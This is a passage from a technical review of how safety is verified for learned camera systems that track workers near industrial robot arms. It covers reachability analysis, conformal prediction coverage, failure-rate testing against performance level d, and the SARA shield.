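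The limits are sound for the renderer but often very wide. Li and colleagues measure the average distance between the lower and upper colour of a pixel, which can be at most 1.73. For a toy bulldozer and a camera shift of 10 cm, the average was 0.85, compared with 0.31 among randomly sampled views. The calculation took 45 minutes for an 80-by-80-pixel image. For a real garden and a small sideways shift, the average was 1.10, compared with 0.08 among sampled views. Limits that wide allow almost any picture, so a verifier could rarely prove anything from them. Dividing the camera's range into smaller parts tightens the limits but takes longer. In one scene, using 200 parts instead of 100 reduced the average from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

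The same method can bound changes in the scene itself. In one test, Li and colleagues let the trees in a scene move by up to a metre while the camera stayed still. A developer could model a worker's movement in the same way, but the study computes sets of images and does not pass them through a perception network or a controller.

### From moving parts to a reachable set

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends verification from moving objects to the behaviour of the controlled system. The controllers are networks that turn a picture directly into a motor command. The verification starts from a range of possible states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees, and must find every state that could follow.

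It first splits the scene into entities that each move in a simple way. In Acrobot, a simulated chain of two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point. The second also rotates, and it moves with the end of the first. Each entity has its own picture and a mask that shows how much of each pixel the entity covers. The software computes linear bounds on the picture and the mask as functions of the entity's movement.

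It then puts the scene back together. Suppose a link with brightness 0.2 moves in front of a background with brightness 0.9 and covers between 30 and 60 percent of a pixel over the range of angles. If α is the covered share, the pixel's brightness is 0.9 × (1 − α) + 0.2 × α, which lies between 0.48 and 0.69. With several entities, the formula multiplies the shares so that nearer entities hide those behind them.

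A verifier passes the bounds for the complete picture through the network and obtains a range of motor commands. It then applies the equations of motion to the current states and these commands to get a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a reachable set several steps ahead. SARA shield also uses reachable sets, but it starts from a measured pose with known error limits and does not verify a network.

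Estornell and colleagues tested the method on a single pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot. The controllers were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels as input. The method produced useful reachable sets for several steps in all three systems. Under such movements, earlier methods could not produce a useful set for Acrobot or the cart, even for a single step.

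The sets grew with each step, most clearly for the second link of Acrobot, and they tended to be looser for larger images. At the largest image size, bounding the possible images for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. These times are acceptable for checking a design in advance, but the check also needs exact equations of motion. No such equations exist for a worker, who chooses how to move, so a developer would have to allow for every movement up to some maximum speed.

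### Planning for the worst perception error

Another approach leaves the image out of the calculation and assumes only that the estimated state is never wrong by more than a known amount. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use this assumption to compute every state from which perception errors could cause an accident. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of a runway. In a version with discrete time steps, the method works backwards from the end of the period with the rule

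V(x) = min( l(x), min over e of V(x′) )

Here x′ is the state that follows if the controller acts on the estimate x + e, where e can be any error within the limit. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin that any series of such errors could produce. If V(x) is positive, the system stays safe when it starts from x.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, using a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They took the error limit from test images and varied the share of observed errors it covered. With the original controller, they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limit covers up to 99.68 percent of the errors. At 99.7 percent the proof failed, but a controller with different settings was still safe.

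A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 500 in 20 seconds. At 99.68 percent coverage, an average of 1.6 of those would have larger errors than the method assumes. A single bad estimate may do no harm, since the next one can correct it, but the proof does not apply to a run that contains even one.

The calculation is much better than testing at finding rare failures. In a second simulation, a lunar rover drives in the dark while its position estimate gets steadily worse. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, and these runs missed many unsafe states that the calculation identified. The calculation was also tighter than the verification tool NNV, whose unsafe regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

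Like COMMIT, the method needs a grid. Its grid must cover all possible states, so the method can't handle a body with 39 joint coordinates. It could protect a worker if the software treats them as a cylinder, but not if the software tracks their hands and elbows separately.

A fixed error limit also has to be large enough for the most difficult image, so it makes the robot too cautious the rest of the time. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes a new limit for each image while the system is running. It assumes that noise or an attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε, and uses a verifier to compute a range that contains the network's answer for the unchanged image. It then widens this range by the largest error the network makes on unchanged images, so the widened range must contain the true state. A safety filter overrides the controller's command if any state in that range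 could become unsafe.

At the bench, the network might place the worker 1.50 m from the arm. If the verifier finds that the network's estimate for the unchanged image lies between 1.42 m and 1.57 m, and the network is never wrong by more than 0.10 m on such images, the worker is at least 1.42 − 0.10 = 1.32 m away. Using this distance instead of 1.50 m lowers the arm's speed limit from 1.02 m/s to 0.86 m/s under the speed rule and settings of Parma and colleagues.

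Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a similar simulated taxiing task. When an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.021 (about 5 levels out of 255), an aircraft without the filter could leave the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the camera's observations. Each step took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary processor, which would add 8 cm to the separation distance in the worked example. But the images had only 8 by 16 pixels, and the verifier's computing time grows with the size of the network.

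The filter also needs a command that improves safety for every state in the range. If an aircraft might be near either edge of the runway, no such command exists, because steering away from one edge brings it closer to the other. This requirement is easier to meet at the bench, since braking is usually the right response wherever the worker is. The assumption about unchanged images is harder to meet, because mistaking an empty glove for the worker's hand can cause an error far larger than 10 cm.

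Perception contracts state such assumptions explicitly. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sayan Mitra and colleagues start by assuming that a vehicle can be kept safe if its perception is perfect. They then determine how much error the perception system introduces, and prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within this band. They can guarantee only statistically that a given network's error stays within the band. They have used this approach for lane tracking and aircraft landing. The term Z_d in the separation distance is a simple perception contract, because the distance is sufficient only if the error in the worker's position stays below Z_d.

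### When the real image lies outside the model

A proof based on generated images doesn't cover any real camera image that the image model can't produce. This problem is manageable for a runway, because the surface is flat and rigid and its markings follow a standard. A lane is similar.

A person is much harder to model. The upper arm and forearm resemble the two links of Acrobot, but they look shorter when they turn towards the camera, and the sleeve folds differently each time. The worker may also carry a cardboard box that hides the chest, or cast a shadow on the bench. If the model has no parameter for the box, the verifier can still prove that the detector finds the worker in every position, but the proof will only cover workers without boxes. Estornell and colleagues' method requires scenes that separate into entities, and they acknowledge that real-world use would need further guarantees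 about the difference between simulation and reality.

A developer could add a margin to every pixel to allow for that difference, but this works only for slight errors in brightness, not for errors in shape. If the model places the edge of a dark sleeve one pixel too far to the left, some pixels are wrong by half the brightness range. Covering that error would require a margin of 0.5 on every pixel, which would again include the uniformly grey image.

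Learned image models can capture variation that nobody knows how to write down. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) varies face images in natural-looking ways and certifies the label a network gives each pixel, such as "eye" or "lip". At one noise level, it certified 84.27 percent of pixels as correct, compared with 26.87 percent for ordinary pixel noise. Face images are closer to the problem at the bench than runway images are, but these portraits show whole faces from the front, and the guarantee covers only variations that the image model can produce. Estornell and colleagues raise the same objection to verification with generated images, because a learned generator may leave out pictures that the real camera would take.

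The methods of Lin and colleagues and of Rober and colleagues need only a limit on the network's error, not a model of the worker's appearance. Developers can estimate that limit from recordings of people with their actual clothes, tools and shadows. But recordings can't rule out larger errors, so developers can only make a statistical claim about how often errors exceed the limit.

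## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a person's position?

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on previously recorded calibration cases to calculate how large a margin to put around its next estimate. The developer chooses a coverage level, such as 99 percent, and the method produces a conformal prediction set, for example a sphere around the estimated wrist that contains the true wrist with at least that probability. The method works for networks of any size and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. It does assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution.

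### From past errors to a radius

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the developer trains the network on one part of the data and sets aside another n recordings for calibration. The software scores each calibration recording, here by the distance between the estimated and the true wrist. If ε is the permitted miss rate, it sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where

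k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. This score, q, is the radius of the sphere around every later estimate.

Suppose ten recordings give errors of 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.6, 5.9 and 8.4 cm. For a permitted miss rate of 20 percent, k is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so the radius is 5.9 cm. For 10 percent, k is 10 and the radius is 8.4 cm. For 5 percent, k is 11, but there are only ten errors. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the set then contains every possible answer, so the guarantee still holds but is useless to the robot.

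*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a proof much like this one. Let s be the error on a new image. If the cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the errors. The sphere contains the true wrist exactly when s is one of the k smallest, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k was rounded up, this is at least 1 − ε. In the example, the two usable radii have coverage of 9/11, or 81.8 percent, and 10/11, or 90.9 percent.

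### What a strict target costs

The rule works only if k is no larger than n, a condition that *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls feasibility. Coverage of 99.99 percent therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the radius is the largest error among them, so a single badly labelled recording can determine it.

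Even 99.99 percent coverage allows an average of nine misses per joint over the 90,000 frames that the camera takes in an hour. The earlier calculation for performance level d gave a limit of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame. Calibrating a single joint to that limit would take at least 3.4 billion cases, or more than four years of continuous video, even if every frame counted as a separate case.

The stated probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A particular set may contain few difficult cases. If the 9,999 cases are independent, there is a 14 percent chance (0.9998 to the power of 9,999) that the resulting radius misses more than twice as often as intended. A developer who uses the largest error as the radius needs about 115,000 independent cases to be 99.999 percent confident that the true miss rate is below one in 10,000. The textbook *Theoretical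 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats coverage for a single calibration set separately, as training-conditional coverage.

### Average coverage can hide a dangerous posture

Suppose workers stand in 98 percent of the frames and kneel in the other 2 percent. If the sphere always contains a standing worker's wrist but misses a kneeling worker's wrist half the time, its coverage is 99 percent. This is marginal coverage, an average over the population. It can hide poor coverage for one worker, one kind of glove or the moment when somebody reaches towards the arm.

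Conditional coverage would mean that the predicted set contains the person's true position with the same probability for every image. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can provide this without assumptions about the data. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), the only set that always achieves it is the set of all possible answers. This is because the calibration data almost never contain a copy of the new image, so they can't rule out a huge error on it.

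Developers can make the sets larger for difficult images by dividing each calibration error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty. If the calibrated factor is 3, an estimated uncertainty of 1 cm gives a radius of 3 cm, and 4 cm gives 12 cm. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) does this for forecasts of human movement, with an uncertainty estimate that grows when an input's features are unusual compared with the training data. On Human3.6M, a standard set of indoor motion recordings, the 10% of forecasts with the highest estimated uncertainty had 1.79 times the average error. The scaling is therefore informative, but a network can also estimate low uncertainty when its error is large, and the guarantee remains marginal.

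Another option, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group of cases separately. A developer could use one radius for standing workers and another for kneeling workers, but a 99.99 percent target would then require 9,999 cases in each group. The software also has to choose the group from the image, so the guarantee for the kneeling group covers the images it classifies as "kneeling", which may not include every worker who is kneeling.

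### One joint or the whole body

A forecast of 13 joints at ten moments contains 130 positions, and an error in any of them could put part of the body outside the computed volume. Thumm and colleagues calibrated a separate sphere for each joint and moment at 99.99 percent coverage. Only 0.016 percent of positions fell outside their spheres, but 1.3 percent of forecasts had at least one position outside. Hossain and colleagues' intervals each cover one coordinate with 95 percent probability. A forecast of 13 joints at 25 moments has 975 coordinates, so on average about 49 would lie outside their intervals.

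Simultaneous coverage means that every actual position lies inside its predicted set. The simplest way to get this is to divide the permitted miss rate among the positions, because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the individual miss probabilities. For 99.99 percent coverage of all 130 positions, this takes about 1.3 million calibration forecasts. Scoring each forecast by its largest error takes only 9,999, but the same radius must then cover both a hip now and a hand 0.4 seconds later, unless the developer scales the errors first.

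*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the regions smaller by using the tendency of errors in connected joints and successive moments to occur together. It combines the errors of all joints at each moment into one score, giving less weight to errors that are usually large, such as those of the wrists. It then looks for the lowest thresholds, one for each moment, such that about 90 percent of the calibration forecasts have scores below the threshold at every moment. On CHICO, recordings of 20 operators doing assembly-line tasks with a robot, the regions contained the whole movement in 89.86 percent of cases. A method that divides the miss rate among the moments covered 96.18 percent, but its regions were almost twice as large by the study's measure.

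Wei and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for any amount of data, but their rule can fail when data are scarce. Suppose a forecast covers two moments with independent errors, the target is 90 percent, and the thresholds come from nine forecasts. The rule requires the errors of all nine forecasts to stay below the thresholds, so the threshold for each moment is the largest of the nine errors at that moment. A new forecast's error stays below the threshold with probability 0.9 at each moment, so the probability for both moments is 0.81, which is below the target. The measured coverage suggests that this shortfall is small with enough data, but the same amount of data would be scarce for a target of 99.99 percent.

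The study also tested collision warnings on two of the operators. The software gave a warning if the forecast brought a limb within 20 cm of the robot arm, or if at least 20 percent of a wrist's region overlapped the danger zone. Adding the regions raised the share of collisions it detected from 47 to 68 percent, but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 82 to 65 percent. The software still missed almost a third of the collisions, possibly because a wrist can be in the danger zone even when less than 20 percent of its region is. Another possible reason is that the 90 percent coverage comes from collision-free recordings, and people may move differently just before a collision.

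The robot also needs the set as a volume in physical space. *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2026) calibrates forecasts in a latent space, the internal coordinates that a network uses to represent a movement. Translating the whole set exactly into physical space would preserve its coverage, but an approximation that leaves part of it out would not. According to Thumm and colleagues, the method covered only 79.3 percent of the real poses in Human3.6M, against a target of 95 percent, so it missed about four times as many as permitted.

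### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the calibrated radius in a robot's path planner. A network predicts where each pedestrian will be, and the planner keeps the robot away from that point by the required safety distance plus the radius. If the pedestrian is within the radius of the predicted point, the robot is at least the safety distance away from them. The planner repeats the calculation at every step, so it can use small one-step radii instead of the much larger ones needed to predict a whole path in advance.

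One simulation used three pedestrians, 20 time steps and 2,000 calibration runs. It allowed a 5 percent chance of failure for the whole run, divided equally among the time steps. The predicted regions contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 test runs. The guarantee required only about 475, so the regions were larger than necessary.

In the CARLA simulator, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came too close in one of 100 runs, while the target allowed five. The experiment did not strictly follow the theorem. Each run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the allowed 5 percent among only 30 because they had too few calibration runs. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each look-ahead time and let the planner relax the distance rule when necessary.

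A 5 percent failure rate is far too high for a machine that works all day. The CARLA runs lasted 30 seconds, so a robot that repeated them continuously could come too close six times an hour.

The proof also assumes that the robot does not affect how people move. This is plausible for a cautious car but not for a robot arm at a workbench, where a worker reaches for a part because the arm has just moved away. If the developer records workers beside a slow arm and then uses the calibrated radius to justify a faster one, the workers may move differently and the radius may no longer be large enough. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this problem by updating the robot's behaviour in rounds. Thumm and colleagues point out that such planners also assume that the robot measures people's current positions exactly, which a camera with a neural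 network does not do.

### Why video frames are not exchangeable

In a video, each frame closely resembles the one before it, and shuffling the frames destroys that pattern. The 9,999 frames needed for 99.99 percent coverage would fill less than seven minutes of video. If the worker holds each posture for about two seconds, those minutes contain only about 200 different postures.

Lindemann et al. and Wei et al. avoid this problem by treating a whole sequence as one case. Frames within a sequence may then depend on one another in any way, but the developer needs thousands of sequences instead of thousands of frames. Sequences from the same worker also resemble each other. For a guarantee about a worker who was not in the recordings, each person counts as one case, so data from 20 operators can support a guaranteed probability of at most 20/21, or 95.2 percent.

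Published coverage figures often don't test coverage for new people or workplaces. On Human3.6M, Wei and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same person. Hossain and colleagues shuffled short segments of recordings before dividing them between calibration and testing, which makes the two sets exchangeable but gives little evidence about coverage in a new factory. They state that when exchangeability fails, their intervals are empirically calibrated but not guaranteed.

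Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to the calibration cases that most resemble the new one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the coverage is then at least

1 − ε − Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i. The number dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the scores changes if that case and the new one trade places. Suppose half the weight is on recordings from the same shift, with d = 0, and the other half is on recordings from another shift, with d = 0.04. The guarantee then falls by two percentage points. This hardly matters for a target of 90 percent, but it turns 99.99 percent into 97.99 percent, which allows about 200 times as many misses.

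In *CUPS*, Zhang and Carlone (2024) applied weighting to a network that estimates a person's pose and body shape from 16 video frames. They aimed for 90 percent coverage on three datasets. Ordinary calibration achieved between 81.0 and 85.2 percent. Weighting raised this to between 86.2 and 89.0 percent, still short of the target.

These figures are measurements more than guarantees. The proof of the weighted formula requires weights that do not depend on the calibration data, but Zhang and Carlone computed theirs from how closely each estimate matched the truth. Their sets also contain every body pose that a second network scores well enough, with no direct limit in centimetres. To use such a set, a robot would need a volume that encloses all of its poses, but Zhang and Carlone only sampled poses from the set.

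### Adapting to change, or preparing for it

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the miss rate while the system is running. After each prediction, it changes the working rate εₜ according to

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ × (ε − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10 percent and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and makes the next set larger, while each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance only if there are nine successes for every miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10 percent however people's behaviour changes. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) uses the method to plan paths among moving agents, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses it to build shields, which restrict a robot to safe actions.

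A guarantee on the long-run average does not ensure that the system covers the person at any particular moment. The system could miss the worker's hand in all 25 frames of a one-second reach, cover it in the next 225 frames, and still meet a 10 percent target for misses. The system also has to find out whether each prediction was correct. For a forecast, it can use the camera to see where the person went half a second later. Checking a pose estimate requires another sensor.

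Distributionally robust methods enlarge the sets in advance so the guarantee holds for every population within a chosen distance of the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues suggest this for pedestrians who react to the robot, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies it to planning in changing surroundings. If a change affects at most 0.5 percent of cases, calibrating at 99.5 percent still gives at least 99 percent coverage. But for a target of 99.99 percent, the change would have to affect fewer than one case in 10,000, and a new lamp or new overalls could easily affect more.

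*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) connects conformal prediction with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the errors move as well as how many of them change. This measure can suit strict targets better. If new lighting increases every error by at most 2 cm, adding 2 cm to the radius fully preserves the coverage. But the developer has to know that limit beforehand and cannot get it from recordings made under the old lighting.

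## Can a learned camera system reach the required failure rate?

Calibration recordings alone cannot show that a camera system achieves the miss rate that performance level d (PL d) implies. Developers therefore need other evidence that the system has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The most direct evidence would be a long period of operation without a dangerous failure.

### Three million hours without a failure

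Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). For λ = 10⁻⁶, this probability falls to 5 percent at

T = ln(20) / λ = 3.0 million hours

which is about 340 years for one robot. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same factor, 2.99, to road tests of automated cars. A thousand robots running day and night would need 125 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours.

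Passing such a test at 95 percent confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of getting through without a failure. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, this does not mean the system is 95 percent likely to be good enough.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is ten times stricter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its table, which requires 30 million failure-free hours for the range that PL d covers. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* traces this figure to the lower end of the range, 10⁻⁷ per hour. One possible reason it gives is that a single component should account for only a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole safety function.

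Retraining the network would restart the count. Daniels and Tudor hold that any software change restarts it unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the operating conditions must also stay the same. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it were started on 1 March 2016, it would run for four years without a fault and then fail. They conclude that many statistical models of software failure deserve no confidence.

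Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accept failure rates as a measure of software reliability, but they found that testing can establish only modest reliability. In one program they analysed, developers had repaired faults after each of 130 failures. By then the total test time was 70 times the program's current mean time to failure, and this ratio was still growing. Even if the ratio stopped growing, reaching a mean time to failure of a million hours would take 70 million hours of testing and repair.

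Evidence gathered before a test can shorten it. Suppose developers are already 90 percent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷. Under the method of Zhao and colleagues, which assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief, 830,000 failure-free hours would make them 95 percent sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁶. For cars, the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Developers have much less basis for such confidence in a camera system that relies on neural networks.

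Tests of learned perception beside real robots are still tiny by comparison. *KoARob*, by Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, combines three pose detectors to protect a worker who unpacks parcels brought by an industrial arm. They tested the detectors on 1,100 labelled images of ten people, taken at 10 per second, or less than two minutes of work. No detector alone placed every joint within 50 cm of its true position, but the merged output always had an estimate within 30 cm. They write that the system would have to prove reliable for at least three years before it could qualify for any performance level. Even a mean time to dangerous failure of three years corresponds to a failure rate 38 times the limit for PL d.

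### A stop that is always available

Thumm and colleagues use conventional software, which engineers can prove correct, to decide whether the arm may move. Statistical evidence is then needed only for the body positions that this software receives.

The conventional part is SARA shield. Every few milliseconds, it takes the robot's next small planned movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path. It computes the space that each part of the arm could occupy before the arm stops, and the space that each part of the worker's body could reach in that time. The arm makes the movement only if these spaces do not overlap. Otherwise, it brakes using the manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

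The proof of safety works by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. It then makes a movement only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards, so it never reaches a position from which it cannot stop safely.

In their 2024 study of the shield, Thumm and colleagues assumed that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s. If a measurement is wrong by at most 2 cm and is 50 milliseconds old, and the movement and the stop together take 300 milliseconds, the hand could end up anywhere within 0.02 + 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.58 m of its measured position. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues report in *SaRA* that computing such regions takes a few microseconds.

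This precision lets the robot complete much more of its path. The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary arm, then simulated the arm's movement under three safety rules. When the arm stopped for anyone within 1.17 m of its base, it completed 6.8 percent of the path it would have covered without restrictions. Stopping only when its reachable set met a person's raised this to 59.2 percent. Allowing contacts too weak to injure raised it to 92.6 percent.

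In 2026, Thumm and colleagues replaced the motion-tracking system of the earlier study with cameras and neural networks.

### From two images to a volume

The pose network (a version of YOLO) returns a position for each joint and a covariance matrix that describes how uncertain that position is in each direction. Triangulation and the forecasting network carry this uncertainty forward to the ten predicted poses.

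The forecasts are not especially accurate. Given true poses as input, they were wrong by an average of 69.4 mm after 0.4 seconds, compared with 57.3 mm for the best competing method. Thumm and colleagues suspect that this is because their network predicts fewer joints than the others. For safety, the average matters less than whether the region around each forecast is large enough. The software draws a sphere with radius

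r = α × s

around each predicted joint, where s is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. Conformal calibration sets the factor α separately for each joint and moment, at 99.99 percent coverage.

The predicted moments are 40 milliseconds apart, so the software expands each sphere between them at 2.0 m/s, by up to 8 cm. It then encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, running from one joint to the next. The capsule's radius is the larger of the two spheres' radii plus an allowance for the body part's thickness, taken from a standard table of body measurements.

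A simpler method based on ISO 13855 makes no forecast and instead expands the calibrated sphere around the current position at 2.0 m/s in every direction, which adds 80 cm to its radius after 0.4 seconds. The resulting sets had a median volume of 0.686 m³, compared with 0.090 m³ for the forecast sets, a 7.6-fold difference. The forecast sets therefore let the arm keep working much closer to the person.

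### When the input looks unfamiliar

The calibrated factors are valid only for inputs like those in the calibration data. The system therefore scores each new image and each sequence of poses on how much it differs from the training data. Thumm and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 10 percent of ordinary inputs would count as out-of-distribution (OOD).

The software replaces each flagged pose with the pose it had forecast for that moment, because each forecast needs 50 poses in a row. If a detector flags 5 percent of poses at random, 92.3 percent of 50-pose sequences contain at least one flagged pose, so discarding flagged poses would disable most forecasts. The software accepts a new forecast only if the movement looks normal and the last three poses came from images. Otherwise it keeps using the previous forecast, which runs out after ten frames (0.4 seconds).

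On the test recordings, this rule produced a valid new forecast in 74.74 percent of time steps, compared with 68.70 percent when all 50 poses had to come from images. The average error rose by only 1.9 percent. In the remaining quarter of time steps, the robot would have had to rely on an older forecast or stop. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration does not cover reused forecasts, but they expect these to resemble the calibration data more than an OOD input would.

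In the main experiment, using the detectors to remove out-of-distribution inputs eliminated only two of the 436 failed forecasts. Removing a random tenth of the inputs would have eliminated about 44.

The detectors did well on easier tests. The probability that an unusual input scored as more unusual than an ordinary one was 0.9976 for the image detector and 0.9858 for the movement detector. But the unusual images were pictures of tigers, and the unusual movements were recordings with their frames shuffled. Neither test shows whether the detectors would notice a smeared lens or a worker half hidden by a machine. The software also scores only one of the two stereo images, so a fault in the other camera would not trigger the image detector.

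### From failed forecasts to failures per hour

Let F be the event that at least one joint lies outside its sphere at one of the ten moments. Let D be the event that the arm touches the worker after the shield has approved the movement. If every joint is inside its sphere, the shield's check rules out contact, so D can happen only when F does. This gives

PFHd = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where P(D | F) is the probability of contact once a forecast has failed and N is the number of checks in an hour. At one check every 4 milliseconds, N is 900,000.

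Thumm and colleagues estimated P(F) from recordings of one person. Successive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so failures come in runs, and a thousand forecasts contain much less information than a thousand independent cases. The researchers reduced the sample size to account for this and added a statistical margin. Their published result corresponds to an upper limit of 0.0130 on P(F).

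The estimate of P(D | F) comes from replaying the failed forecasts in a simulation. Each replay placed the person at a random position and orientation within 10 m of the robot and started at a random point in a pick-and-place movement. In 265 billion replays, the arm touched the person four times.

Four contacts could be a lucky result, so the calculation uses a higher number. If the expected number were 21.5, four or fewer contacts would occur only about five times in a million. The bound is therefore

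PFHd ≤ 900,000 × 0.0130 × 21.5 / (2.65 × 10¹¹) = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

with 99.999 percent confidence for the two limits together. This is only just below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. A fifth contact would have raised the bound to 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, although at 95 percent confidence even five contacts would leave it well below the limit.

The table compares this result with other ways of building the sets. All of them start from the same learned pose estimates.

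| How the sets are built | Median volume | Limit on P(F) | Contacts | PFHd bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at 2.0 m/s (ISO 13855) | 0.686 m³ | 0.0029 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, one factor α for all joints and moments | 0.413 m³ | 0.0005 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Forecast, separate factors | 0.090 m³ | 0.0130 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, no conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.18 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

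The formula gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the ISO method, not the published 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but this does not change the ranking.

Without calibration, the spheres come directly from a bell-curve formula and the networks' own uncertainty estimates, which are clearly far too small, and the bound rises steeply to about one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

A single factor for all joints and moments looks like the better choice for safety. It makes the bound 50 times lower, which puts it in the range of PL e, and the median volume of its sets is still smaller than that of the ISO method. However, the largest 5 percent of its sets exceed 6.4 m³, about twice the corresponding figure for the ISO method, and would often stop the robot unnecessarily.

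### How much rests on the simulation

By these figures, up to 11,700 of the 900,000 checks in an hour could use a forecast that misses part of the worker. The bound is low only because few of these misses lead to contact in the simulation. P(D | F) is at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

Most misses are probably harmless. A joint may lie only slightly outside its sphere, the worker is usually out of reach, and to cause harm the arm would have to be moving toward the small uncovered part of the body. But the simulation has to be realistic enough to predict events that happen a few times in 265 billion replays.

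The usual PFHd calculation for hardware makes no such allowance. For the two electrical switches that stop the robot in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a dangerous failure counts whether or not anybody is near the robot. By that stricter count, the camera system would fail thousands of times an hour.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because the camera delivers a new image only every 40 milliseconds and so one bad forecast counts in about ten checks.

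The bound is probably too optimistic in other respects. Each replay moves a recorded failure to a new place but keeps the error from the original images. If the person had been standing beside the arm, the arm might have hidden a hand from the camera and made the error larger. The formula also multiplies P(F) by P(D | F) as if failures were no more common close to the robot. If they were ten times as common there, the bound would rise to nearly 10⁻⁵.

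The result also depends on people spending 2.3 minutes an hour in the robot's path. A worker who assembles parts with the robot may be there for 30 minutes an hour, which would raise the bound about thirteenfold to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, twelve times the limit for PL d.

### What the recordings leave out

The replays use the same 436 failures about 600 million times each. The statistical margin accounts for random variation in where the simulation places the person, but not in which failures the recordings contain. Suppose one failure in 1,000 is a gross error with 1,000 times the contact risk of the others. Leaving out such errors would halve the estimated risk. A sample of 436 failures would have a 65 percent chance of containing none of them, even if the failures were independent.

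All 436 failures also come from a single person in the Human3.6M dataset, whose recordings do not include a robot. The calibration data come from half the recordings of another person. The spheres missed joints at 1.6 times the calibration's target rate, which suggests that the two people moved differently. The study does not estimate how much a third person or a worker in bulky gloves would differ. It also assumes that nobody else is in view.

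Thumm and colleagues removed all test movements in which a body part moved faster than 2.0 m/s, because the ISO method assumes that no body part exceeds that speed. Such speeds occur in ordinary life. An earlier version of the study assumed a maximum of 1.6 m/s but reported that some recorded movements were faster, and that the ISO sets contained only 97.93 percent of joint positions. Fast movements are probably among the hardest to forecast, so removing them may make the learned system look safer than it is.

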